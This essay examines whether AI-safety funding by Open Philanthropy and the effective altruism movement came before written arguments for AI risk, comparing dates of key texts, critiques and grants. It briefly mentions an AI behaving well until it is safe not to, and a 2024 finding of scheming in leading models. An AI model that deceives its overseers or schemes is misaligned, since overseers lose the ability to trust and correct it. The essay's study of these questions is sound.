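Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019 and defends claims about the arrival, goals and power of advanced AI. Garfinkel recommended it in 2020 as the best introduction to AI risk, partly because it relied less than other accounts on a single scenario. Russell criticizes giving machines fixed objectives, however they are built, so his argument applies only loosely to deep learning.

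Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (March 2020) touches on every premise except speed. It is a long book on existential risk in general and covers AI in about fifteen pages, so it shouldn't be counted as a book-length treatment of AI risk.

In September 2020 Richard Ngo published *AGI safety from first principles* as a series of posts. He defends the claims about arrival, goals, power and permanence in turn, as they apply to machine-learning systems. It is the earliest text on the list to make a full case for AI risk based on machine learning.

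Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines appeared the same month and argues only about when transformative AI might arrive. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody might be able to afford it. Until then, the published support for a date had been thin, consisting largely of expert surveys, such as those of 2011, 2014 and 2017, and shorter reviews like Open Philanthropy's October 2015 page on timelines.

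Joseph Carlsmith's April 2021 report on power-seeking AI defends every premise except the one about speed and assigns a probability to each of six steps. Multiplying them gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A reader who thinks one step is half as likely can halve the estimate, which was not possible with *Superintelligence*.

| Text | Date | Length | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
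| Omohundro | February 2008 | 10 pages | Argument |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | 38 pages | Argument |
| Chalmers | 2010 | 59 pages | Full case, for arrival and speed only |
| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | May 2012 | 15 pages | Argument |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | 328 pages | Full case |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | 29 pages | Machine-learning case, for goals only |
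| *What failure looks like* | March 2019 | about 5 pages | Machine-learning case, in outline |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | June 2019 | about 40 pages | Machine-learning case, for goals only |
| *Human Compatible* | October 2019 | about 340 pages | Full case |
| *The Precipice* | March 2020 | about 15 pages on AI | Argument |
| *AGI safety from first principles* | September 2020 | about 30 pages | Full case and machine-learning case |
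| Cotra's draft report | September 2020 | about 170 pages | Machine-learning case, for arrival only |
| Carlsmith's report | April 2021 | about 60 pages | Full case and machine-learning case |

A full case for AI risk has therefore existed since mid-2014, and one adapted to machine learning since September 2020. The six-year gap matters less if the 2014 argument holds for any sufficiently intelligent agent, however people build it, because the later texts then only add detail.

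Garfinkel thought trained systems were different because their goals and abilities take shape together. In a comment in the 2020 thread, he gave the example of a house-cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust. Its makers would notice the bad goal long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could use a door handle. He argued that an accident could end humanity only if promising training methods converged on a murderous system and nobody noticed the problem until the system existed. He doubted both. *Superintelligence* offers a partial answer, which is that a clever enough system would behave well until it was safe not to. That answer is stronger if abilities arrive suddenly, so it depends partly on the premise about speed.

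### The critics

Garfinkel said in 2018 that very little substantive written criticism of the arguments for AI risk existed. He was right about *Superintelligence*, but the earlier arguments had met more resistance than his statement suggests.

The economist Robin Hanson debated the speed premise with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in November and December 2008. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson accepted that growth could become much faster, but doubted that one project would race ahead of everyone else.

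Chalmers's article then drew 26 responses across two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers (2012) answered them in the 27-page *The singularity*, concentrating on contributors who had engaged with his article in detail, since others had used it as a starting point for their own ideas. The exchange is about as close as the subject came to ordinary academic scrutiny before 2014, but it mostly concerned whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and much of the rest was about minds and uploading. Yudkowsky also replied on LessWrong to Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of MIRI's plans.

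Criticism became shorter after *Superintelligence*. Hanson answered the book in July 2014 with a blog post repeating his doubts about how quickly AI would improve. In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan published a numbered response to Yudkowsky (Econlib 2016), which is nearly the point-by-point rebuttal that Garfinkel could not find. It mostly defers to Hanson on speed, and on goals it replies that no creature is "automatically nice", including humans. Caplan also wished that Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame, which Carlsmith did five years later.

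That September the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used his own survey of AI researchers to dispute Bostrom's survey evidence. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in November that the book was valuable for its explanation of why superintelligence could be dangerous, not for any prediction that it would come soon. Both sides made reasonable points, but about different premises.

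The programmer Maciej Cegłowski criticized the whole argument for AI risk in an October 2016 conference talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He listed the argument's premises, disputed those about speed and goals in particular, and then argued that the belief had bad effects on the people who held it. A writer for MIRI replied at length in January 2017. The talk addressed the goals premise two years before Garfinkel did, though some of it is mockery, which makes it easy to dismiss.

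Doubts about sudden jumps in AI progress became influential when people worried about AI took them up. In February 2018 Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, which argued that a gradual takeoff was more likely. Around the same time AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace had started with Christiano, published a reference page on how likely a discontinuity was. Garfinkel credited Grace and Hanson with good critiques more than a decade old, and thought Christiano's post had done much to shift views. He added that he saw no clear reason it couldn't have been written in the mid-2000s. This suggests that the community had not been waiting for evidence, since the objection was already available and persuaded people once one of their own had made it well.

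Detailed criticism of the power premise came later. In January 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a 210-page report arguing that advanced AI might arrive as many separate services rather than a single agent that could seize power. The argument resembles Karnofsky's point about tools but is much longer. That September the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and Russell and others disputed this online.

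| Critic | Date | Length | Main premises attacked | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | November–December 2008 | a two-month blog debate | Speed | Yudkowsky, in the debate |
| Commentators on Chalmers | 2012 | 26 pieces | Arrival, speed | Chalmers, 2012 |
| Karnofsky | May 2012 | one long post | Goals, power | Yudkowsky, 2012 |
| Caplan, in Econlib | March 2016 | one post | Speed, goals | – |
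| Etzioni | September 2016 | one article | Arrival | Russell and Dafoe, November 2016 |
| Cegłowski | October 2016 | one talk | Speed, goals | MIRI, January 2017 |
| Christiano; Grace's group | February 2018 | a post; a reference page | Speed | Discussion on LessWrong |
| Garfinkel | October 2018 | one talk | Speed, goals | Forum comments |
| Drexler | January 2019 | 210 pages | Power | Discussion on LessWrong |
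| LeCun and Zador | September 2019 | one article | Power | Russell and others, 2019 |
| Garfinkel, with Lempel and colleagues | July 2020 | 158 minutes | Speed, goals | Video reply, 2020 |
| Reviewers of Carlsmith | December 2021 | a set of reviews | All | Carlsmith, with the reviews |

Criticism of the speed premise, with replies, goes back to 2008, six years before the book that relied on that premise most. There was little criticism with replies before 2019 of the premises about goals and power, which the newer arguments depend on far more. Premise-by-premise criticism of a complete case, with replies, first appeared in the reviews of Carlsmith's report at the end of 2021.

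Detailed public arguments against AI risk were still scarce in 2022. *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (Grace, 2022) had five entries that August. Two were Garfinkel's, and one was the 2008 debate, in which half of the contributions come from Yudkowsky. Grace marked the list as incomplete, and it omits Drexler, Etzioni and Caplan, but she had followed these arguments for over a decade and still started with only five entries.

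### Did Garfinkel criticise the right arguments?

Several readers thought Garfinkel had attacked a case nobody had made. Soren, who presented his reply at an online AI safety reading group, argued that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He also objected to the interview format, writing that critical analysis of a text needs exact references, which an interview cannot give.

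Lempel replied that Garfinkel had written down parts of his criticism in four documents, one of which went through the main arguments step by step. Soren had seen them and dismissed them early on, which he conceded might have been a mistake. But the step-by-step document was a set of slides, and the most detailed of the four was a draft. Soren's reply was 80 minutes of video. To check who had read Bostrom correctly, a reader would have had to compare a 158-minute interview, some slides and two recorded presentations with a 328-page book.

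The comments under the 2018 talk contain a more specific version of the objection. Garfinkel had described the standard scenario as one in which a system first becomes enormously capable and then receives a simple goal. One reader had never understood the classic texts that way. On this reader's account, the jump in capability comes from an AI improving itself, which already requires a goal, and the stories about typing "make paperclips" into a finished machine illustrate other points. A second reader thought the order mattered, because a system that is already very capable should be less likely to misunderstand what its programmers want. The first reader replied that the argument did not need the premise about misunderstood values. The second asked why people had included it, then, and said this sounded "a bit like justification drift".

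Soren's objection is probably right about some passages, since Garfinkel was summarising a literature aloud in an interview. If so, *Superintelligence* was a better justification than Garfinkel allowed. But a detailed case should make clear which premises it needs, and four years after the book's publication, well-informed readers disagreed about that.

The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed from the exchange. Garfinkel later clarified in a forum comment that he didn't think Bostrom's two 2012 theses were false. He thought they came nowhere near establishing a high risk by themselves, although many presentations had treated them as almost enough.

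### Reasons that people had not written down

People can have an idea years before anyone writes it down. Garfinkel said in a 2018 talk that he had started asking people worried about AI exactly which reasons they found convincing. Their answers varied, and many were ideas they had wanted to write blog posts about but never had. He recommended that somebody interview them and help them write up their reasons, which he thought would take little time.

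Christiano is a likely example. A participant in the 2020 thread suspected that Christiano had always had his concerns and had merely begun to explain them more publicly. If so, they predated *What failure looks like*, and a grantmaker who knew him could have acted on them before it was published.

In November 2018, a month after Garfinkel's talk, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the annual reviews of AI safety charities on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed how this policy complicated their assessments. The policy covered research results more than reasons for worrying about AI, but it also made it harder for outsiders to judge whether researchers were making progress on the problem.

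### Who paid for the texts

Open Philanthropy funded none of the arguments published before 2015, because it had not yet made any grants in the area. Oxford employed Bostrom, and MIRI supported Yudkowsky. MIRI's main backers at the time were Jaan Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel. Chalmers was an academic with no stake in the field, though he said his article grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which MIRI ran under its old name.

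The later authors were much closer to the institutions that had committed themselves:

- Three of the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, whose judgement Karnofsky had relied on for his forecast six weeks earlier.
- Christiano worked at OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy.
- *Risks from Learned Optimization* had a MIRI researcher among its authors, and MIRI had received several grants.
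- Russell ran the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to start.
- Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded.
- Cotra and Carlsmith were on Open Philanthropy's staff and wrote their reports for it.

Of the seven texts from 2019 to 2021, only Ngo's came from outside this circle, and he had recently worked on safety at DeepMind.

A funder that pays people to find out whether its premises hold is doing roughly what Garfinkel asked for. Carlsmith's 5% estimate was also hardly advocacy, since Ord had put the risk from AI at one in ten over the next century. But people whose employers had already prioritized AI wrote most of these texts, so their agreement that AI matters is weaker evidence than agreement among independent writers would be. It is also hard to know which reports nobody wrote because the answer seemed obvious to people at these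 organizations.

Open Philanthropy also funded some of the critics. *Timeline of AI safety* records its grant of $264,525 in June 2016 for work by Hanson, who had raised his doubts about speed eight years earlier. AI Impacts received $32,000 that December and $100,000 in May 2018. The three grants total just under $400,000, or about 0.7% of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI risk from 2016 to 2018, and they mostly supported general research on AI's future. Garfinkel and Drexler both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

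Hanson, Grace and Garfinkel returned to the argument repeatedly over several years. Caplan, Cegłowski and Etzioni had other jobs and little reason to spend months arguing in detail against a danger they did not believe in.

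## Setting the dates side by side: did commitment come before written justification?

This section uses five commitments to represent the movement's turn towards AI safety: Open Philanthropy's first grant, 80,000 Hours' decision to rank AI first, the first year Open Philanthropy awarded over $10 million, the first poll in which leaders gave most of their votes to the long-term future, and the first survey in which most members rated AI a top or near-top priority. The table compares their dates with those of the earliest text of each grade: Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, and the reviews of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Gaps are in calendar years.

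| Commitment | Argument (2008) | Full case (2014) | Full case for machine learning (2020) | Full case with answered criticism (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Open Philanthropy grant (2015) | Text first, by 7 | Text first, by 1 | Grant first, by 5 | Grant first, by 6 |
| AI ranked first by 80,000 Hours (2016) | Text first, by 8 | Text first, by 2 | Ranking first, by 4 | Ranking first, by 5 |
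| First year above $10 million (2017) | Text first, by 9 | Text first, by 3 | Money first, by 3 | Money first, by 4 |
| Most leaders' votes go to the long-term future (2017) | Text first, by 9 | Text first, by 3 | Leaders first, by 3 | Leaders first, by 4 |
| Most members rate AI top or near-top (between 2020 and 2024) | Text first, by 12 or more | Text first, by 6 or more | Unclear | Unclear |

Every marker of commitment except the members' majority came after *Superintelligence* and before Ngo's series, and this is true whether commitment is dated from 2015, 2016 or 2017. People who disagree about whether the movement committed too early are therefore mostly disagreeing about what counts as a justification, and deciding which grant was the first serious one won't settle that.

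The leaders' row is the least certain. The 2017 poll was the first of its kind, so most leaders may have turned to the long-term future earlier, conceivably before *Superintelligence* came out. They were also voting on a fund for the long-term future in general. In later polls on how to divide the movement's resources, leaders gave AI only 28% to 30%, so no poll has shown a majority of them favoring AI itself.

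The two right-hand columns count only texts that cover the whole argument. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applied the premise about goals to machine learning in June 2016, before the year above $10 million and the leaders' poll. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the speed premise in 2008, before any of the commitments. If partial texts like these count, six of the eight cells that put commitment first would put writing first instead. In the other two, the first grant still came before *Concrete Problems*, and the 80,000 Hours ranking probably did too.

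If a written justification is a detailed public case that others can check, the 2014 column applies, and the justification came first. But the definition also requires reasons why AI risk deserves *priority*, and a book can argue fully that AI is dangerous without comparing it with malaria or factory farming. The earliest detailed comparisons came later: Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's criteria to AI in May 2016, after its first AI grant, and Wiblin's full profile for 80,000 Hours appeared in 2017, after the ranking it supported. On this narrower reading, both institutions acted before publishing a detailed comparison, although Open Philanthropy had committed very little by then.

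### How much money each text preceded

A table of dates gives a first grant and a $55 million grant one row each, so it leaves out most of what Garfinkel cared about. The next table shows how much of Open Philanthropy's roughly $216 million in AI awards from 2015 to 2021 had already gone out when each text appeared. The last column excludes the three largest awards, one to OpenAI and two to CSET.

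| Text | Awarded by then, $ millions | Share of the total | Share without the OpenAI and CSET awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, July 2014 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Karnofsky's two posts, May 2016 | at most 1.7 | under 1% | at most 2% |
| Christiano's *What failure looks like*, March 2019 | about 116 | about 54% | about 33% |
| Ngo's series, September 2020 | 120 to 134 | 56% to 62% | 38% to 53% |
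| Carlsmith's report, April 2021 | 134 to 177 | 62% to 82% | at least 53% |
| Reviews of Carlsmith, December 2021 | nearly 216 | nearly all | nearly all |

Funders had awarded between half and two-thirds of the money before anyone published a complete case for AI safety work that addressed the kind of AI companies were building. The share is smaller if multi-year awards are spread over their terms, since only about $91 million would have been available to spend by September 2020, but Open Philanthropy had already promised the rest.

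*Superintelligence* came out about a year before the first grant, but Karnofsky was already leaning toward AI safety before that. In an account that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he quotes what he wrote in June 2014, a month before the book came out. He guessed then that people were neglecting the problem without good reason, and hoped to make it a priority if that proved right. The book and its reception strengthened that leaning. Looking back, he thought he had been slow, and hoped to recognise the next such cause faster.

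Karnofsky's posts of May 2016 preceded about 97% of the $51 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety by the end of 2017, but they argued for a smaller commitment than the one that followed. Karnofsky described a "bet" mainly of senior staff time, promised a formal review in about a year, and wrote that it could be "a long time before we are recommending large amounts of giving". Ten months later Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million, which was 59% of the $51 million. It published its specific justification for that grant, the value of a partnership, with the award.

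The posts fit some of the later grants much better. Karnofsky wanted more institutions with policy expertise working on how governments and companies should react to transformative AI, and CSET's founders proposed to do something close to that in 2019. He also hoped to fund fellowships, and Open Philanthropy later ran an AI fellowship.

The posts also relied less on a sudden jump in AI abilities than *Superintelligence* did. Karnofsky wrote that rapid and unexpected progress could make the risks worse, but he didn't argue that the risks depended on it. Falling confidence in a sudden jump after 2017 therefore weakened the funder's published case much less than the book's. This is the best reason for treating the funder separately from the wider movement, many of whose members came to AI through Bostrom.

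Those members read the book before they changed careers, but in some cases the field had already moved past its arguments. In his 2020 thread, Garfinkel said that the classic arguments had become more prominent outside the core of AI safety researchers than inside it, and still influenced people's career decisions. A student who changed course in 2018 after reading *Superintelligence* had a detailed written reason, but future colleagues might have given a different one.

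### Honest explanations of a lag

If we hold the movement to the strictest standard, its commitments came years before the justification. Several things could explain that order without anyone having reasoned badly.

People may have had good reasons that they hadn't published. If so, somebody should remember those reasons circulating earlier, and the reasons should hold up once written down. There is some evidence that they did circulate earlier. Karnofsky's May 2016 post already pointed readers to a series of blog posts by Paul Christiano. A colleague of Garfinkel's remembered that in the summer of 2017, staff at key organisations and people at the Leaders Forum were saying that something else had replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's model of the risk. That was half a year before Christiano's influential post on takeoff speeds.

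This memory helps the movement less than it seems to, because if leading people had dropped the 2014 model by the summer of 2017, the book can't justify what they did afterwards. The reasons that replaced the model weren't published in any detail until 2019 or later. Open Philanthropy's forecast of when transformative AI might arrive had also rested on private conversations, and Karnofsky gave the lack of detailed public analysis as one reason to be cautious about it. Ajeya Cotra's draft report provided such an analysis in September 2020, by which time Open Philanthropy had awarded more than $118 million since Karnofsky's post.

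Another possibility is that the early grants were bets made to learn. In that case, grantmakers should start with small sums, say what they want to find out, and wait for the answer before making large grants. The first steps seem to fit this pattern. Open Philanthropy awarded $1.2 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In their early overview of AI risk, Karnofsky's team said they had not researched or vetted it as thoroughly as their usual recommendations.

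The increase from $6.6 million to $43.2 million is harder to explain as the result of learning. Karnofsky's conversations with 25 researchers had made him only slightly more positive, and the grant to OpenAI was more an opportunity to influence one organisation than a response to a finding. Funding meant as a way to learn should also have some chance of leading the funder to stop. If bad news never comes, we can't tell from the record whether the funder would have stopped.

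The commitments may also have paid for the texts. A centre that opens in 2016 needs time to hire people, and they need time to write, so a book in 2019, such as Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, is about what one would expect. The reports that Cotra and Carlsmith wrote as Open Philanthropy employees also fit this explanation. If so, the lag is a sign that the grants worked. By 2020 people in the field were setting out their reasoning more openly. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), the transcript of a talk to a Stanford student group, is one researcher's attempt to say which beliefs his choice of work depended on. He warned that his views had shifted moderately over the previous year and that he expected to find many of his statements dumb a year later.

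Unfortunately, a movement that wanted to justify a decision it had already made would also pay for writing. It helps a little to check whether the writers ever disagreed with their funders. Carlsmith's fairly low estimate of the risk is a sign of independence, and so is the criticism that Garfinkel and Drexler wrote at an institute Open Philanthropy funded. But none of them concluded that the cause should lose its funding, and it's unclear how many people with that view would have taken the job.

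Finally, people may have acted on trust. It can be sensible for someone who can't judge a technical argument to rely on somebody who can. If trust explains the lag, people who knew one another should have moved together, and those further from the source should have had less detailed reasons. Garfinkel's colleague described people around him in 2016 and 2017 spending a long time interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. For a while they were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing who these people were or how short their timelines were. He thought most of them, himself included, would have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

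Trust can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. In September 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had come to take AI risk more seriously and to think better of the effective altruism community and of speculative projects. He added that these changes had been driven by other factors, "including by each other". He trusted the community more partly because it had been early on AI, and that trust was part of why he took AI more seriously.

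Counting the same evidence twice could have made Karnofsky too confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he started at even odds that AI risk was serious, and that the reception of *Superintelligence* was three times as likely if the risk was serious as if it wasn't. He should move to 75%. If he then treats the community's conviction as separate evidence of the same strength, he reaches 90%. But if he trusts the community only because the book's reception proved it right, its conviction adds no evidence and he should stay at 75%. He actually had other grounds for trusting the community, including its early interest in farm animal welfare and pandemics, which he had investigated separately, so any double counting was partial.

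### Signs of motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning also predicts that commitment comes before justification. It further predicts that people will keep their conclusion when a reason for it fails, that they will gain something from holding it besides being right, and that criticism will be scarce or ignored.

The reasons given for prioritising AI safety did shift. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply on LessWrong, called the point about justification drift "quite apt". It gave MIRI as an example, because the case for MIRI's view increasingly relied on newer worries, including that training might produce a system containing an optimiser with its own goal, and that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool current systems.

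Whether this is rationalisation or refinement depends on how much of the old case survives. A reader of Garfinkel's thread compared the classic arguments to the early stage of a science, a vague picture that people later filled in, and thought the only mistake had been to take the picture for the whole argument. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought the old and new versions shared a core idea that systems more powerful than people might have goals that differ from ours in subtle but important ways, and that nobody could stop them. He didn't count fast progress as part of that core, and he wasn't sure anyone could turn the core into a rigorous argument that works.

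People who lose one reason for a belief should become less confident in it, unless they gain a similarly strong reason at the same time. Garfinkel's estimate of the risk fell about tenfold. For the community there are only survey ratings, and AI's average rating rose between 2015 and 2020, while the speed premise was losing support. That rise doesn't settle whether people became less confident, because respondents were rating how many resources AI should get. A person could have halved their estimate of the risk and still raised their rating after learning how few people worked on it.

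Garfinkel made a more troubling argument, which doesn't depend on the dates of texts and grants. Many of the objections that changed people's minds after 2017 had been available for a decade, and little new evidence had come in about when advanced AI would arrive. He argued that the community had therefore either been wrong earlier for no good reason or gone wrong more recently. He thought people should have been criticising the classic arguments and adapting them to machine learning in the few years just after *Superintelligence*, when the first large grants went out. That weakens the reply that thinking takes time and that recognising the force of an old objection is progress.

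Garfinkel pointed out in 2018 that AI offers social rewards because it is unusually fun to talk about and gives a surprising, contrarian answer to the question of what matters most. Sceptics who weren't experts might keep quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. Events would provide little correction either, because the long-run future hasn't happened yet.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad traces the interest in existential risk partly to transhumanism, an older movement concerned with using technology to transform human life. He adds that this history doesn't mean the ideas lack arguments.

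Such explanations are easy to produce, so they need checking against individual cases. In the 2020 thread, Garfinkel's colleague suggested that views had changed because younger people with a machine learning background had joined. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that he, Christiano and a third researcher had come from other areas of computer science, and had moved into machine learning because they thought it a better approach than MIRI's. The colleague then withdrew that part of his explanation.

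The scarcity of criticism reflects the critics more than the movement. Garfinkel thought sceptical AI researchers wouldn't spend the time. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that academic journals add to the problem. Two had rejected his paper criticising arguments that AI systems will seek power, and one editor worried that publishing a critique would give those arguments legitimacy. Thorstad applies a similar standard himself. He won't answer forum posts in journals, and he wrote his paper on the intelligence explosion because Bostrom and Chalmers had defended the idea in serious academic work. This standard leaves a thin record on both sides, because advocates publish where philosophers won't reply and philosophers then report finding nothing to answer.

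Thorstad's own work shows what the movement missed by not having more critics of this kind. He argues that a high risk of extinction can make reducing it *less* valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, for ever, and count each century that humanity survives as one unit of value. Humanity can then expect four more centuries. Removing the whole risk for one century raises this to five, a gain of one century:

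expected centuries = (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4

gain from one safe century = 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1

Suppose the risk drops to 0.001% a century once the present danger is over. Surviving this century is then worth about 100,000 centuries, and removing the same 20% risk gains about 20,000. The longtermist case for AI safety depends very heavily on such a drop. A common reason for expecting one is that well-behaved advanced AI would prevent later disasters, but the longest written discussion of this reason that Thorstad could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. Someone who wants to protect people alive today doesn't need to assume this drop, because a 10% chance that everyone is killed is bad enough. But for anyone who chose AI over malaria for the sake of the far future, an important step in the argument had still barely been written down years after the money moved.

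### What the order of events can't show

All of these explanations predict that some commitments will come before some texts, so finding that order does little to distinguish them. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that motivated reasoning drove the shift. If motivated reasoning would produce the observed order 90% of the time, and the honest explanations 70% of the time, the suspicion should rise to about 24%.

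Evidence about how people handled particular arguments is more useful. Open Philanthropy read the 2015 open letter in a way that favoured the cause whether or not the signatories were worried, which supports the critics. Karnofsky reversed a position he had defended at length and sought out sceptics, which counts against the critics' view. The best evidence is probably in files that outsiders haven't seen. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote internal recommendations before its leaders approved grants, so dated copies would show which reasons they had at the time and how often a proposed grant was rejected because its case was weak.

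Statistics can't do much to help. Even the correlation of 0.65 between year and giving in Grilo's seven yearly totals is compatible with no trend at all. Adding up the money doesn't help much either, because the result depends on the dates of a few grants. Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million to CSET in January 2019, two months before Christiano published *What failure looks like*. If the paperwork had taken three months longer, the share of the money that preceded his post would have been 28% instead of 54%, with no change in anyone's reasoning.

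The rows of the first table aren't independent either. Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours, staff of both organisations voted in the leaders' polls, and 80,000 Hours advised many of the members who later answered the EA Survey. Four of the five commitments fall after one book and before one series of posts, but this apparent pattern may reflect a single decision that spread through a group of friends. The effective altruism movement also turned to AI only once. The nearest comparisons are Open Philanthropy's other new causes, where it published less before spending more, and the same few people made those decisions.

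Choosing the texts in hindsight adds a less obvious bias, because the table includes works that people remember. Finding a careful 2012 essay that nobody read would change a date, although the essay could hardly have justified grants by people who had never seen it.

### Funding and research in the rest of the field

Money and writing seldom arrive together in AI safety, so a lag between them is less suspicious than it would otherwise be. A 2026 dataset of 323 events in the field's history compares grants in each research area with the number of papers on it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, had about 37 times as many papers as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. Grants outpaced papers in governance and in agent foundations, the abstract theory of ideal agents that MIRI pursued.

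This weakens the charge a little. If funding came before the written arguments in some areas and after them in others, a lead of a few years doesn't by itself suggest bad faith. But governance is the most relevant area, since it includes CSET, and there the funding did come early.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the dataset's compiler measures each area against the field's average number of papers per dollar, so some areas were bound to land above it and others below. The result for interpretability also depends on leaving out what companies such as Anthropic spend on their own research. And the number of papers on a subject doesn't measure how well anyone has argued for prioritising it. A hundred papers on looking inside neural networks could appear without one explaining why a donor should choose AI over bed nets, and a single good report could make that case in a year when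 hardly anybody published. The finding makes the lag look ordinary, but it doesn't replace the missing arguments for prioritising AI safety.

### What later progress in AI can settle

AI has advanced a great deal since these decisions. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found scheming in five of the six leading models it examined. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, for the first time, a model had completed a 32-step network-attack scenario. People who moved early can reasonably say that they were right to worry, and that the field would be worse off if they had waited for the written arguments to be complete.

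That bears on whether the bet was good, but much less on whether anyone had argued for it well, because an argument's quality depends on what its readers could check at the time. Somebody who buys a house on a hunch and finds oil under the garden has made a good purchase but had no reason to expect the oil. Likewise, if AI had stalled in 2018, that would not have refuted Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance within 20 years, and funding some work on a 10% risk could still have been sensible.

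Success is some evidence of careful reasoning, since careful people are right more often than careless ones. If careful groups make the right call on such questions 70% of the time and careless ones 50%, one right call multiplies the odds that the group was careful by 1.4, which is a small change.

Events have supported some of the early premises better than others. Karnofsky published the claim in 2016 that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs as general as itself, might be enough for transformative AI. Progress since then has made that look like good judgement. But his evidence was a list of problems that his advisers had not published, so he deserves more credit for the judgement than for the public argument. The 2014 picture of one system leaping far ahead of all the others has fared worse, because several companies have improved their models step by step. Someone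 who moved into AI safety in 2016 because of that picture may have made an excellent career choice for a reason that has not held up.
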